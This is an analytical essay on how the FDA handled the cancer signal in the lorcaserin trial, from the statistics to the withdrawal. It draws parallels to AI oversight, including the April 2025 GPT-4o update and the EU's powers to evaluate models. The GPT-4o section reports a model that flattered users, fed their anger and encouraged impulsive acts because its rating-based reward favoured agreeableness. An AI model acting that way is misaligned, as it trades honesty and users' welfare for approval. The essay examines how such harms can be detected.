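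Subtracting the first count from the second leaves 247 people in the lorcaserin group and 213 in the placebo group, about half of everyone with cancer. Yet if people stopped their pills at a steady rate, they spent only about a fifth of the trial off them. Even in the placebo group, then, the rate of cancer diagnosis was about four times as high off the pills as on them. This is probably because people who feel ill stop taking their pills and are diagnosed weeks or months later. The two teams may also have differed over which diagnoses to include. In either case, an on-treatment count can miss a large share of cancers even when the product did not cause them.

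The 2018 figures were compatible with the harm that the FDA later found. Bohula and colleagues reported a difference of 0.09 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.75, and the FDA's counts differ by 0.65 points, which is within that range. But readers could easily take two nearly equal numbers as reassurance. The trade press was still quoting those numbers in January 2020, when *FDA Warns of Potential Cancer Risk With Weight Loss Drug* (Brennan, 2020) reported the agency's first public warning.

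### Why the count has to continue after people stop

An on-treatment analysis misses any tumour that a drug causes but that doctors find only after the patient has stopped taking the drug. A whole-follow-up analysis includes such tumours, but it will still understate a harm that develops slowly if the trial is short.

Suppose that 1% of people develop cancer each year and that a drug doubles this rate, but the tumours it causes take two years to become detectable. If people take the drug for 3.3 years, the median follow-up in CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, the extra tumours appear only in the last 1.3 years. Cancer is then found in 3.3% of people not taking the drug and 4.6% of those taking it, a ratio of about 1.4, even though the drug doubles the rate. If researchers followed everyone for two more years without the drug, the remaining tumours would appear and the figures would rise to 5.3% and 8.6%,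 a ratio of about 1.6. Christian Hampp, the FDA epidemiologist who wanted breast cancer among the trial's outcomes in 2012, had asked for this kind of follow-up.

Researchers can also leave out cancers found soon after the trial starts, because those tumours were almost certainly there before the first pill. They choose a latency period, such as six months or a year, and count only later diagnoses. Hampp and other FDA staff did this in a September 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found a higher cancer risk on lorcaserin for every latency period beyond 180 days, according to an extract quoted in *Report on FDA Belviq Recall Decision Provides New Information About Excess Cancers* (Lamb, 2020). Lamb is a lawyer who was looking for clients with claims over the drug.

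A drug that causes cancer slowly would be expected to produce a widening gap, but a chance imbalance among late diagnoses would produce the same pattern. The results for different latency periods share most of their cases, so their agreement adds little evidence. Six months is also early for a new tumour to grow large enough to find. If lorcaserin did raise the number of cancers that soon, it probably sped up the growth of tumours that people already had.

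Because an on-treatment analysis suits quick side effects better, investigators may want to run both. They should decide in advance which one they will rely on for each harm, so that they can't pick the more convenient answer afterwards.

### How strong the evidence was

The FDA's announcement gave a hazard ratio for heart attacks and strokes but none for cancer. Its counts are enough for a rough calculation, and the figures in this part come from that calculation, not from the agency. With 6,000 people in each group, the risk ratio (the share with cancer on lorcaserin divided by the share on placebo) is 462/423, or 1.09. The standard error of its logarithm is:

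√(1/462 − 1/6000 + 1/423 − 1/6000) ≈ 0.065

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.96 to 1.24, and the p-value is 0.17. If lorcaserin had no effect on cancer, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. AACE's *FDA Requests Withdrawal of Belviq XR (lorcaserin) from the Market* (2020), from an American association of endocrinologists, gives the same ratio and p-value, and reports one extra person with cancer for every 154 treated over the course of the trial.

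By the usual 5% standard this result is not statistically significant. But the trial had little chance of reaching significance if the true increase was small. With 885 people diagnosed, the standard error of the log ratio is about 2/√885. To have 80% power, the trial needed a true ratio r large enough that:

ln r = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√885 ≈ 0.19

That makes r about 1.21. If lorcaserin really raised the cancer rate by 9%, the trial had only about a 25% chance of producing a significant result. Confirming such an increase with 80% power would take about 4,200 people with cancer, and a new trial of the same length would need about 57,000 participants to produce that many cases. The FDA staff wrote that they could not rule out chance and that another trial to settle the matter was not feasible.

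If we start by treating every size of effect in either direction as equally plausible, the probability that lorcaserin increased cancer at all is about 91%. That sounds much more alarming than a p-value of 0.17, although both numbers come from the same data. The starting assumption is doubtful because it gives no special weight to the possibility of no effect, and many drugs have no effect on cancer.

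Suppose instead that a reader is weighing "no effect" against "some increase". The trial can multiply the odds of an increase by at most 2.5, and it reaches that maximum only if the reader expected an increase of exactly the size observed. A reader who gave lorcaserin a 10% chance of causing cancer before the trial should then give it at most 22%, and one who started at 30% should end at no more than 52%. The trial alone did not settle the question, so earlier evidence matters a good deal.

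The deaths also suggest harm, but they don't settle the question either. Bohula and colleagues counted 219 deaths from any cause on lorcaserin and 202 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.31). The FDA staff found that deaths from cancer were more frequent on lorcaserin and called this "troubling". More thorough medical examinations in one group could find more cancers without any real increase, but they could hardly explain more deaths.

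### The separate cancers

MedPage Today, a medical news site, published counts for five types of cancer in its report on the FDA staff article, and Lamb reproduces them. The table adds a p-value for each. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming the drug makes no difference and each new case is equally likely to fall in either group.

| Cancer | Lorcaserin | Placebo | p-value | p-value × 20 |
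|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 16 | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.026 |
| Lung | 40 | 25 | 0.08 | over 1 |
| Colon and rectum | 26 | 14 | 0.08 | over 1 |
| Liver and bile ducts | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | over 1 |
| Leukaemia | 12 | 6 | 0.24 | over 1 |

The last column adjusts for the number of cancers that reviewers could have looked at. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests and see whether the result is still below 0.05.

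Only the pancreatic result passes, and it would still pass with up to 38 comparisons. Nobody had decided beforehand which cancers to compare, so whether 38 is enough is a matter of judgment. Twenty is a reasonable count if only cancer types are included, but the investigators also recorded psychosis, suicidal thoughts, low blood sugar and many other harms, and an equally uneven split in any of them would have attracted attention.

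*From diabetes to tumor growth* describes another heart trial, which gives some idea of how many pancreatic cancers to expect. The trial tested saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, in 16,492 people followed for a median of 2.1 years. Five people on saxagliptin and 12 on placebo developed pancreatic cancer, about 0.5 cases per 1,000 people per year across both groups. The lorcaserin trial had almost the same overall rate. At that rate, each of its groups would have had about nine cases, so the 16 on lorcaserin was high and the 2 on placebo was unusually low. The comparison is rough because everyone in the saxagliptin trial had diabetes, which is linked to pancreatic cancer, compared with 57% in the lorcaserin trial. Still, part of the gap between the lorcaserin and placebo groups probably reflects good luck in the placebo group.

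The saxagliptin trial also shows why results for a single type of cancer call for caution. There were 5 pancreatic cancers in the saxagliptin group and 12 in the comparison group, which, if taken literally, would suggest that the drug prevents more than half of pancreatic cancers. In a trial of a related drug, sitagliptin, the counts were 9 and 14, again lower in the drug group. The review treats these results as exploratory.

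The five cancer types in the table add up to 104 cases on lorcaserin and 51 on placebo, a difference of 53. Across all cancers in the trial the difference was 50, so the other types together were about equally common in the two groups. This is compatible with a drug that promotes a few kinds of cancer, but we would also see it if chance had spread the cancers unevenly and someone had then listed the types with the largest gaps.

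### The rat tumours and later evidence

Pancreatic cancer did not stand out in the rats. *Unraveling the serotonin saga*, a review of weight-loss drugs that act on serotonin, describes abnormal masses in breast and brain tissue at the two higher doses, and the European assessors had also listed tumours of the skin and nerve sheath. The rats' liver tumours most closely match the human results, but the assessors had attributed them to a mechanism specific to rodents.

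The FDA staff nonetheless thought the rat study made a human cancer risk more plausible, arguing that an increase in several types of cancer among patients reflected the pattern in animals. A substance can cause tumours in different organs in rats and people, so a mismatch does not show that the drug is safe. But if an excess in almost any organ would count as a match, finding one adds little support for the theory. The rat tumours are a reason to start with a higher estimate of the probability that lorcaserin causes some kind of cancer, but they do little to support the pancreatic finding in particular.

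The trial was also poorly suited to test the most prominent signal from the rats. Nearly two thirds of the participants were men, who rarely develop breast cancer. In the on-treatment count, four people on lorcaserin and one on placebo had a fibroadenoma, the benign breast growth common in the treated rats. Three people on lorcaserin and two on placebo had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. These counts are too small to support the signal or rule it out.

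Any protection against cancer from weight loss on lorcaserin was probably too slight to hide much harm from the drug. *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer* cites a study of women in Iowa in which those who lost at least 9 kg had 14% fewer obesity-related cancers. People on lorcaserin lost only 2 or 3 kg more than those on placebo.

Researchers from the group behind that review later pooled CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 with the three trials that had supported approval. Their meta-analysis also found more cancers on lorcaserin, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was not much of an independent check, because CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 was much larger and longer than the other trials and supplied most of the cases. A reader who thought, based on the rat studies, that lorcaserin had a 30% chance of causing cancer would still end up at roughly 50%.

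### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The tests before release went well, but they did not measure the harm that followed. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

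OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The second explains that developers adjust a model after its initial training by rewarding the responses they prefer. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. The company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff assessed it separately.

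Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked it for dangerous uses and had experienced staff talk to it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version.

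Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required for release measured it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had good numbers and a few uneasy testers. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

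In both cases, people inside the organisation knew of a risk and left it out of the main outcomes. The lorcaserin investigators did record cancers, and heart attacks were a sound measure of heart safety, though not of cancer risk. OpenAI's main measure had a more serious flaw. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model gets better ratings, so the harm itself improved the test results. Testing with more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

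Measuring flattery directly would have required very few people. Suppose trained raters, unaware of which version they were reading, would find undue flattery in 10% of the old model's conversations and 20% of the new one's. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that difference would take about 260 conversations per version, compared with 385,000 users per group to detect a 20% rise in signs of suicidal planning. If OpenAI had kept the conversations from its A/B test, it could also have scored them afterwards, much as the FDA recounted the cancers. Developers can reuse a randomised comparison in this way for any harm that can be detected in the data.

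The company's staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

This speed was possible because users could recognise flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot. Neither account included a measure of whether anyone had come to harm, for example by acting on a bad idea that the model had praised. In the first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A version that gradually made people more dependent, without saying anything absurd, could have passed the same tests and stayed in use for months.

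### User reports and usage logs

User reports work best for harms that are unusual, appear quickly and are easy to connect with the product. Cancer in middle-aged dieters is common, develops slowly and is hard to trace to a drug. A doctor with 154 patients on lorcaserin would have seen about 12 of them develop cancer during the trial, compared with about 11 without the drug, and nobody could have identified the extra case. User reports would also be poor at revealing that an AI model makes slightly more of its users lonely, or makes them slightly worse at their jobs. Each person affected could explain the change in other ways and would have no particular reason to complain.

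The number of reports is also a poor guide to the size of a harm. Developers don't know how many people noticed a problem and didn't report it, and a news story can multiply complaints overnight about a model that hasn't changed. Reports are still the best way to learn of a harm that nobody thought to measure. A developer can use the descriptions in them to search its stored conversations or add a new outcome to a trial.

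Usage logs cover every user, which removes nearly all the uncertainty due to chance. Suppose that 900 million people use a chatbot each week and that the share showing signs of suicidal planning rises from 0.15% to 0.18% after an update. The rise is more than 100 times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the rise could have come from exam season, a celebrity's suicide, an influx of younger users or a change in the detection tool, and more data will not separate these causes from the update.

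Analysts can rule out some alternative explanations. They can compare the same people before and after the change, so that an influx of new users can't account for the difference. They can compare countries that received the update on different dates. They can also track something the update could not plausibly affect, such as the share of people asking about the weather. If that share changes too, the mix of users has probably changed. These checks rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of, whereas random assignment also balances the groups on factors nobody has considered, apart from chance differences.

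The lorcaserin case also makes clear that a developer's logs are limited because they follow people only while they use the product, so an analysis based on them is an on-treatment analysis. Someone who becomes deluded after weeks of conversation and ends up in hospital may disappear from the data. If the worst affected users leave, those who remain will look healthier, and the model may seem to be getting safer. In a randomised comparison, the developer can at least see whether more people leave one version than the other.

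### Continuous monitoring

A developer will want to check for harm every day, not only at the end of a trial. With ordinary tests, this creates another version of the many-comparisons problem, because each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. If two versions are equally safe and an analyst tests the accumulating data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue.

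Statisticians have designed tests that stay valid however often someone looks. One of them works like a series of bets against the claim that the two versions are equally safe. The developer assigns equal numbers of users at random to the new version and the old one, and starts with a score of 1. Each time a user shows a warning sign for the first time, the score changes:

- if the user has the new version, multiply the score by 2r/(1 + r)
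- if the user has the old version, multiply it by 2/(1 + r)

Here r is the increase the developer most wants to detect. For a rise of 20%, r is 1.2 and the multipliers are about 1.09 and 0.91. If the versions are equally safe, both outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the score every hour and raise the alarm when it passes 20.

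If the new version raises the rate by 20%, the score will reach 20 after an average of about 720 users with warning signs. With 100,000 users in each group and the weekly rates of 0.15% and 0.18%, about 330 would show signs in the first week. If new people continued to show signs at that pace, the alarm would come after a little over two weeks. A conventional trial with 90% power would need about 1,270 such users. But 720 is only an average, and an unlucky developer may wait much longer.

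This kind of monitoring would not have caught the overall cancer excess on lorcaserin. With r set to 1.2, the FDA's final counts give a score of 0.89, slightly below the starting point. Setting r to 1.09, the observed ratio, raises the score only to 2.4. Pancreatic cancer alone would have scored 44 in a test designed to detect a doubling of the rate. That is still below the threshold of 400 that a developer or drug company watching 20 harms would need for each one to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Watching for many harms requires stronger evidence for each, so rare harms take longer to confirm.

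The guarantee also depends on random assignment. The same calculation on ordinary logs can reliably show that a rate has changed since last month, but the cause might be exam season rather than the model. The calculation also works only for harms that somebody has defined and built a detector for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have monitored thumbs-up ratings with perfect statistical validity and seen nothing wrong.

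Many developers end A/B tests after days or weeks, too soon to detect harms that develop slowly, and then give everyone the preferred version. Keeping a small holdback group on the old version for several months would help, if analysts keep counting people who stop using the product.

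## How the decision to withdraw lorcaserin was made

CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 ended in June 2018, but the FDA did not warn the public about cancer until January 2020. Thirty days later, it asked Eisai to withdraw lorcaserin, and Eisai agreed the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The trial ends |
| 17 July 2018 | Eisai announces that lorcaserin did not increase heart risk |
| 26 August 2018 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the heart results |
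| 25 February 2019 | Eisai announces that the FDA has accepted its application for a new label |
| 14 January 2020 | The FDA warns of a possible cancer risk |
| 13 February 2020 | The FDA asks for withdrawal and Eisai applies for it |
| 17 September 2020 | The FDA formally withdraws its approval |
| 4 March 2021 | The FDA rules out generic versions |

The formal notice of September 2020, the FDA's *Eisai, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Two New Drug Application for BELVIQ*, mistakenly dates the warning to 14 January 2019. The warning itself is dated 14 January 2020. The error makes the FDA appear to have waited 13 months between the warning and the request.

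### Why the warning took 18 months

The FDA counted cancers diagnosed during the trial, so doctors had found them by June 2018. This does not fit the explanation in Harvard Health Blog's *Weight-loss drug Belviq recalled*, which says that researchers kept following the participants after the 2018 paper and that the extra cancers came to light at five years.

Neither the FDA nor Eisai appears to have published the date the agency received the full cancer data. The best clue is Eisai's (2019) announcement that the FDA had accepted an application to add the trial's long-term efficacy and safety data to the drug's label. Eisai hoped to remove the label's statement that lorcaserin's effect on heart disease had not been established. The FDA normally decides within 60 days whether to accept such an application, so Eisai had probably submitted it around the end of 2018, when its final report on the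 trial was also due. The FDA usually aims to complete this kind of review within ten months, which would have been by autumn 2019.

If so, Eisai spent about six months preparing the data and the FDA spent about a year reviewing them. The published results suggested no urgency, because the on-treatment count in the 2018 paper showed almost no difference in cancers. This timeline is a reconstruction, however, and the application may not have contained every cancer record, so the FDA may have had to ask for more.

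If lorcaserin does cause cancer, the delay did some harm. The FDA's estimate of one extra cancer for every 470 people treated for a year implies about one for every 310 people who took the drug throughout those 18 months.

In January, the FDA's *Safety clinical trial shows possible increased risk of cancer with weight-loss medicine* (2020) said that "we cannot conclude that lorcaserin contributes to the cancer risk". It left doctors to consider whether the benefits were likely to exceed the risks for each patient. In a February statement published by the FDA (2020), Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, explained that the warning had been based on a preliminary analysis, and the request to withdraw the drug on a review of the full results. She said the potential risk of cancer outweighed the benefit of treatment. The FDA could reach that conclusion without settling whether lorcaserin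 caused cancer.

### A withdrawal by consent

Under 21 CFR 314.150(d), the FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug at the company's request if the company waives its right to a hearing. Eisai requested withdrawal and waived a hearing on 13 February 2020. The FDA published the formal withdrawal seven months later, making it illegal from then on to distribute lorcaserin across state lines.

Voluntary withdrawal was fast and let Eisai comply with the FDA's request without conceding anything. It also meant that nobody cross-examined the evidence. At a hearing, Eisai's experts could have challenged the FDA's choice of analysis, and the agency would have had to defend it.

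The FDA did make a finding of its own later, when it had to decide whether other companies could sell generic copies. A generic manufacturer relies on the safety record of the original drug, so the FDA must refuse generics if the original left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The FDA's March 2021 notice in the *Federal Register* concluded that lorcaserin had. It gave these reasons:

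- The excess of cancers persisted under several methods of analysis, although the FDA could not rule out chance.
- The animal studies supported the findings in people.
- A change to the label could not deal adequately with the risk.
- Researchers were unlikely to be able to study cancer and reproductive safety readily or ethically in another trial.

The FDA did not explain in its notice why a warning label would not be enough. Warnings work best when doctors can identify the patients at risk or catch the harm early, and the trial offered no way to do either. The FDA could have limited the drug to people who lost the most weight on it, but they have the most reason to keep taking it, and the gap in cancers between the lorcaserin and placebo groups widened with time on the drug.

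The courts did not resolve the question either. Patients with cancer sued Eisai and Arena, including a Florida woman who developed breast cancer after four years on lorcaserin. Her case ended in a global settlement (HarrisMartin, *Eisai, Arena Reach Global Settlement of Belviq Weight Loss Drug Cancer Lawsuits*), reached in early 2023 (Krabbe, 2023, *Eisai Settles Recalled Diet Drug Cancer Claims*). Another woman, who had not fallen ill, sued in New Jersey on behalf of everyone who had bought the drug, arguing that she had paid a price based on the belief that it was safe. Her claim failed for lack of standing, because she had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue in federal court (Inside Class Actions, 2024, *Class Action Claims Seeking Economic Damages for Purchase of Withdrawn Medicine Defeated*).

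### What happens when a company refuses

If Eisai had refused to withdraw lorcaserin, the FDA would have had to give it notice and offer a hearing before withdrawing approval. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to withdraw approval on safety grounds if the evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe.

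The second ground is much easier to meet, because the FDA does not have to prove that the drug harms anyone. In cases about animal drugs, where the law uses similar wording, federal courts have held that the agency must first produce new evidence that raises serious questions about safety. The company then has to show that the product is safe. Eisai could have pointed out that chance would produce a gap like the one in its trial about 17% of the time. But it would also have had to show that lorcaserin was safe despite the combined evidence from the trial and the rat tumours.

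The health secretary can suspend a drug before any hearing if it poses an imminent hazard to public health, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. That power would have been poorly suited to a slow and uncertain rise in cancer.

The withdrawal of Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a contested withdrawal can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 under its accelerated pathway, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence if the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit. That trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the agency held one in October 2022, according to The Hospitalist. The commissioner and the chief scientist made the final decision on 6 April 2023. The FDA announced that the decision took effect immediately and also covered generic versions.

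Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, notes that Makena's withdrawal took two and a half years from the first proposal. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. In every earlier case, the company had withdrawn its drug once the agency made its intentions clear.

The FDA had an easier case against Makena than it would have had against lorcaserin. Makena had accelerated approval, so the failure of its confirmatory trial was itself a ground for withdrawal. It also had known side effects, including blood clots and depression, and no proven benefit to outweigh them. Lorcaserin had ordinary approval and its trial had confirmed that it reduced weight, so the FDA would have had to base its case on safety.

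If Eisai had contested the withdrawal for as long as Makena's maker did, lorcaserin could have stayed on sale until August 2022. By the FDA's estimate, that would have meant about one extra cancer for every 190 people who took it for that whole period. But Eisai would have gained little by fighting, because the FDA had already told patients to stop taking the drug, and anyone who developed cancer on it afterwards would have had a stronger lawsuit.

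### The benefits and harms in numbers

The FDA did not publish a calculation weighing lorcaserin's benefits against its harms, but the trial's results allow a rough one. The table shows the expected effect of one year of treatment on 1,000 people like those in the trial. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published figures.

| Outcome | Best estimate | Range |
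|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 2 more | 1 fewer to 5 more |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | No change | 3 fewer to 3 more |
| New cases of diabetes, if all 1,000 have prediabetes | 7 fewer | 12 fewer to 1 fewer |
| New cases of diabetes, if the 1,000 are a cross-section of the trial | 2 fewer | 4 fewer to none |

Among trial participants with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the diabetic range), 3.1% developed diabetes each year on lorcaserin, compared with 3.8% on placebo. This is one case avoided for every 143 people treated for a year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 33% of participants had prediabetes, so most could not benefit in this way. Lorcaserin also helped some people with diabetes go into remission, according to a summary in Joule, but the table does not include this benefit.

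The diabetes benefit was barely statistically significant, so it was not much more certain than the harm. Lorcaserin may also have delayed some cases of diabetes instead of preventing them.

The drug's main effect was modest weight loss. Doctors treat obesity mostly to prevent the illnesses that come with it, and in 2012 it was still possible to hope that losing a few kilograms would prevent some heart attacks. The trial weakened the case for the drug because it found no such benefit and raised the possibility of a harm.

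For a cross-section of the trial's participants, the estimated number of extra cancers is about the same as the number of diabetes cases avoided. Few people would accept that trade-off for an average weight loss of two kilograms. For people with prediabetes, the choice is less clear, with about two extra cancers for every seven cases of diabetes avoided.

### Acting on a result that chance could explain

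Those estimates assume that lorcaserin really does cause cancer, which the trial did not establish. One way to allow for the doubt is to multiply the harm by the probability that it is real. Withdrawal is then the better choice if:

p × H > B

Here p is the probability that the drug causes cancer, H is the harm if it does, and B is the benefit. Dividing both sides by H gives B/H, the probability above which the drug should be withdrawn.

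To compare the two, someone has to decide how bad a cancer is relative to a case of diabetes. If one cancer is as bad as ten cases of diabetes, and we ignore the value of weight loss itself, then for a cross-section of the trial B is 2.3 cases of diabetes and H is equivalent to 2.1 × 10, or 21 cases. The threshold is therefore 2.3/21, or about 11%. For people with prediabetes, B is 7 cases, so the threshold is 7/21, or about 33%.

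Both thresholds are far below certainty. A reader who put the probability that lorcaserin causes cancer at 10% before the trial could have raised it to at most 22% afterward, enough to withdraw the drug for typical patients but not for people with prediabetes. A reader who started at 30% could have reached 52%, enough to withdraw it for both groups.

The answer depends heavily on values. If a cancer is only three times as bad as diabetes, the threshold for a cross-section of the trial rises to 36%. For people with prediabetes, the drug would then be worth keeping even if it were certain that it caused cancer at the estimated rate. Placing a high value on weight loss would also raise the thresholds.

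A test of statistical significance does not account for the consequences of a wrong decision, because it applies the same 5% threshold whether a drug saves lives or reduces weight by two kilograms. If the FDA wrongly withdrew lorcaserin, patients would lose a modest benefit that some could get from another drug, whereas if it wrongly kept lorcaserin on sale, some patients would develop cancer for very little in return. The same excess of cancers would not have justified withdrawing a drug that prevented many deaths.

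There was little reason to wait for better evidence. Confirming the increase in cancer would have required a trial of about 57,000 people, and the investigators would have had to ask them to take a weight-loss drug to find out whether it caused cancer.

### The case against withdrawal

Eisai (2020) said that it interpreted the data differently from the FDA and maintained that lorcaserin's benefits still outweighed its risks for the people it was meant for. It said it was withdrawing the drug because the FDA had changed its assessment and asked it to. Eisai cited more than 30 trials involving over 22,000 patients over 15 years. These trials offer limited reassurance about cancer, because CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 alone had 12,000 participants and most of the others were too short to detect a slow rise in cancer. Eisai's statement did not include a cancer analysis.

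Florencia Halperin, the doctor who wrote the Harvard Health Blog article, thought it was still uncertain whether lorcaserin increased the risk of cancer. Halperin stressed that the difference in cancer rates was very small and that nobody knew how the drug could cause cancer. Craig Primack, president of the Obesity Medicine Association, was more concerned about the loss to patients. Primack told Healthline, in *Weight Loss Drug Belviq Being Taken Off Shelves Due to Cancer Concerns* (2020), that lorcaserin was one of only four branded drugs approved for the long-term treatment of obesity.

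Another reason for caution is that large trials record many kinds of harm. Across 20 independent kinds, a harmless drug would normally show one or two excesses as striking as lorcaserin's by chance. A regulator that acted on all of them would withdraw many harmless drugs and give companies a reason to run smaller trials or record less.

In the article that Lamb quotes, FDA staff replied that both the animal findings and the consistency of the trial's results supported "a causative effect". The animal findings are the better reply to the argument about luck. They had worried the FDA since 2010, so nobody had picked cancer out of a long list of possible harms just because its result looked bad.

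### The case that the FDA should never have approved it

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, thought the withdrawal came nearly eight years too late. On 26 June 2012, the day before the FDA approved lorcaserin, the group had written to the agency to oppose approval. It described the letter in *FDA Requests Withdrawal of Lorcaserin (BELVIQ)* (2020), an article in its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills. The group had argued that an extra weight loss of about 3% did not outweigh the drug's risks, told patients not to use it, and predicted that it would eventually leave the market.

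The prediction was right, but the newsletter describes Public Citizen's main worry as heart damage, particularly to the valves, which the trial did not confirm. The group also advises against every weight-loss drug, so it would have been right about any that failed.

Its argument about the size of the benefit is stronger. When a drug's benefit is this small, almost any serious harm would outweigh it, and a regulator doesn't need to know in advance which harm it will be. By the same reasoning, the FDA could have required the trial before approval instead of after. Patients would then have gone without a modestly useful drug for several years, and only trial volunteers would have borne the risk.

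### Sibutramine

Ten years earlier, regulators had removed another diet drug, sibutramine, on stronger evidence from a required trial. Sibutramine raises blood pressure and heart rate. In the SCOUT trial, more than 10,000 people with heart disease or diabetes took either the drug or a placebo. Heart attack, stroke, cardiac arrest or cardiovascular death occurred in 11.4% of those on sibutramine and 10.0% of those on placebo, according to *The effect of sibutramine prescribing in routine clinical practice on cardiovascular outcomes*. European regulators suspended the drug in January 2010, and it left the American market later that year.

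| | Sibutramine | Lorcaserin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Heart attacks, strokes and related events | Cancer |
| Main outcome of the trial? | Yes | No |
| Share affected, drug against placebo | 11.4% against 10.0% | 7.7% against 7.1% |
| Relative increase | 16% | 9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 3% to 31% increase | 4% decrease to 24% increase |
| People treated for one extra case over the trial | 71 | 154 |

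The sibutramine result was statistically significant and concerned the outcome the trial was designed to measure. The harm was also about twice as common as lorcaserin's. Sibutramine's benefit was somewhat larger than lorcaserin's, and *Cardiovascular risk and obesity* reports an average weight loss of 4.6% in three trials.

But the sibutramine trial, unlike the lorcaserin trial, included many people who were not supposed to be prescribed the drug because they had heart disease. Sibutramine's defenders could therefore argue that it was safe for its intended patients. Regulators in Europe and the United States removed it anyway, while Brazil kept it on the market. The regulators had the same trial results, so they must have disagreed about something else, such as how far to trust doctors to follow the label.

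### No threshold for cancer

The FDA does not appear to have set a numerical threshold in advance for how much extra cancer would lead it to withdraw lorcaserin. Its limits covered only heart risks, so it had to decide after seeing the results how much extra cancer was too much.

If the FDA had applied the 40% limit for heart attacks and strokes to cancer, lorcaserin would have passed, because the confidence interval for cancer ended at an increase of about 24%. Cancer and major cardiovascular events were about equally common in the trial, at roughly 2% of people a year, so the FDA in effect held the drug to a stricter standard on cancer than on the heart. This is defensible, because the trial found no excess of heart attacks and strokes, whereas the cancer figures suggested harm and were consistent with an earlier warning from animal studies. But nobody could have predicted the decision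 from the FDA's written rules.

A stricter limit would have made harmless drugs more likely to fail. If the FDA had required Eisai to rule out a 20% increase in cancer, lorcaserin would have failed. But with only 885 people diagnosed, a harmless drug would also have failed about 23% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would have required about 1,560 people to be diagnosed, and so a trial nearly twice as large or considerably longer.

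## Who can require a safety study or a withdrawal of an AI model

The FDA could order a trial of lorcaserin after approving it, and could withdraw the drug if the evidence no longer showed that it was safe. As of December 2026, no agency in the European Union or the United States has both powers over a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission comes closest, because it can test a model itself and call for its withdrawal. In the United States, no federal agency has a specific power to do either, and the main state laws cover published safety plans and incident reports.

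### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to highly capable models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

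According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask a developer for documents and information under Article 91. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It does not have to show first that anyone has been harmed.

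The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 in July 2026. The regulation lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it chooses outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

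None of this access extends to the people who use the model. Evaluators could measure how often a model flatters its users, but not whether people who talked to it for a year became lonelier. The Commission could ask for results the developer already has, such as those of an A/B test. These articles do not clearly allow it to order a new trial like CAMELLIA-TIMI 61.

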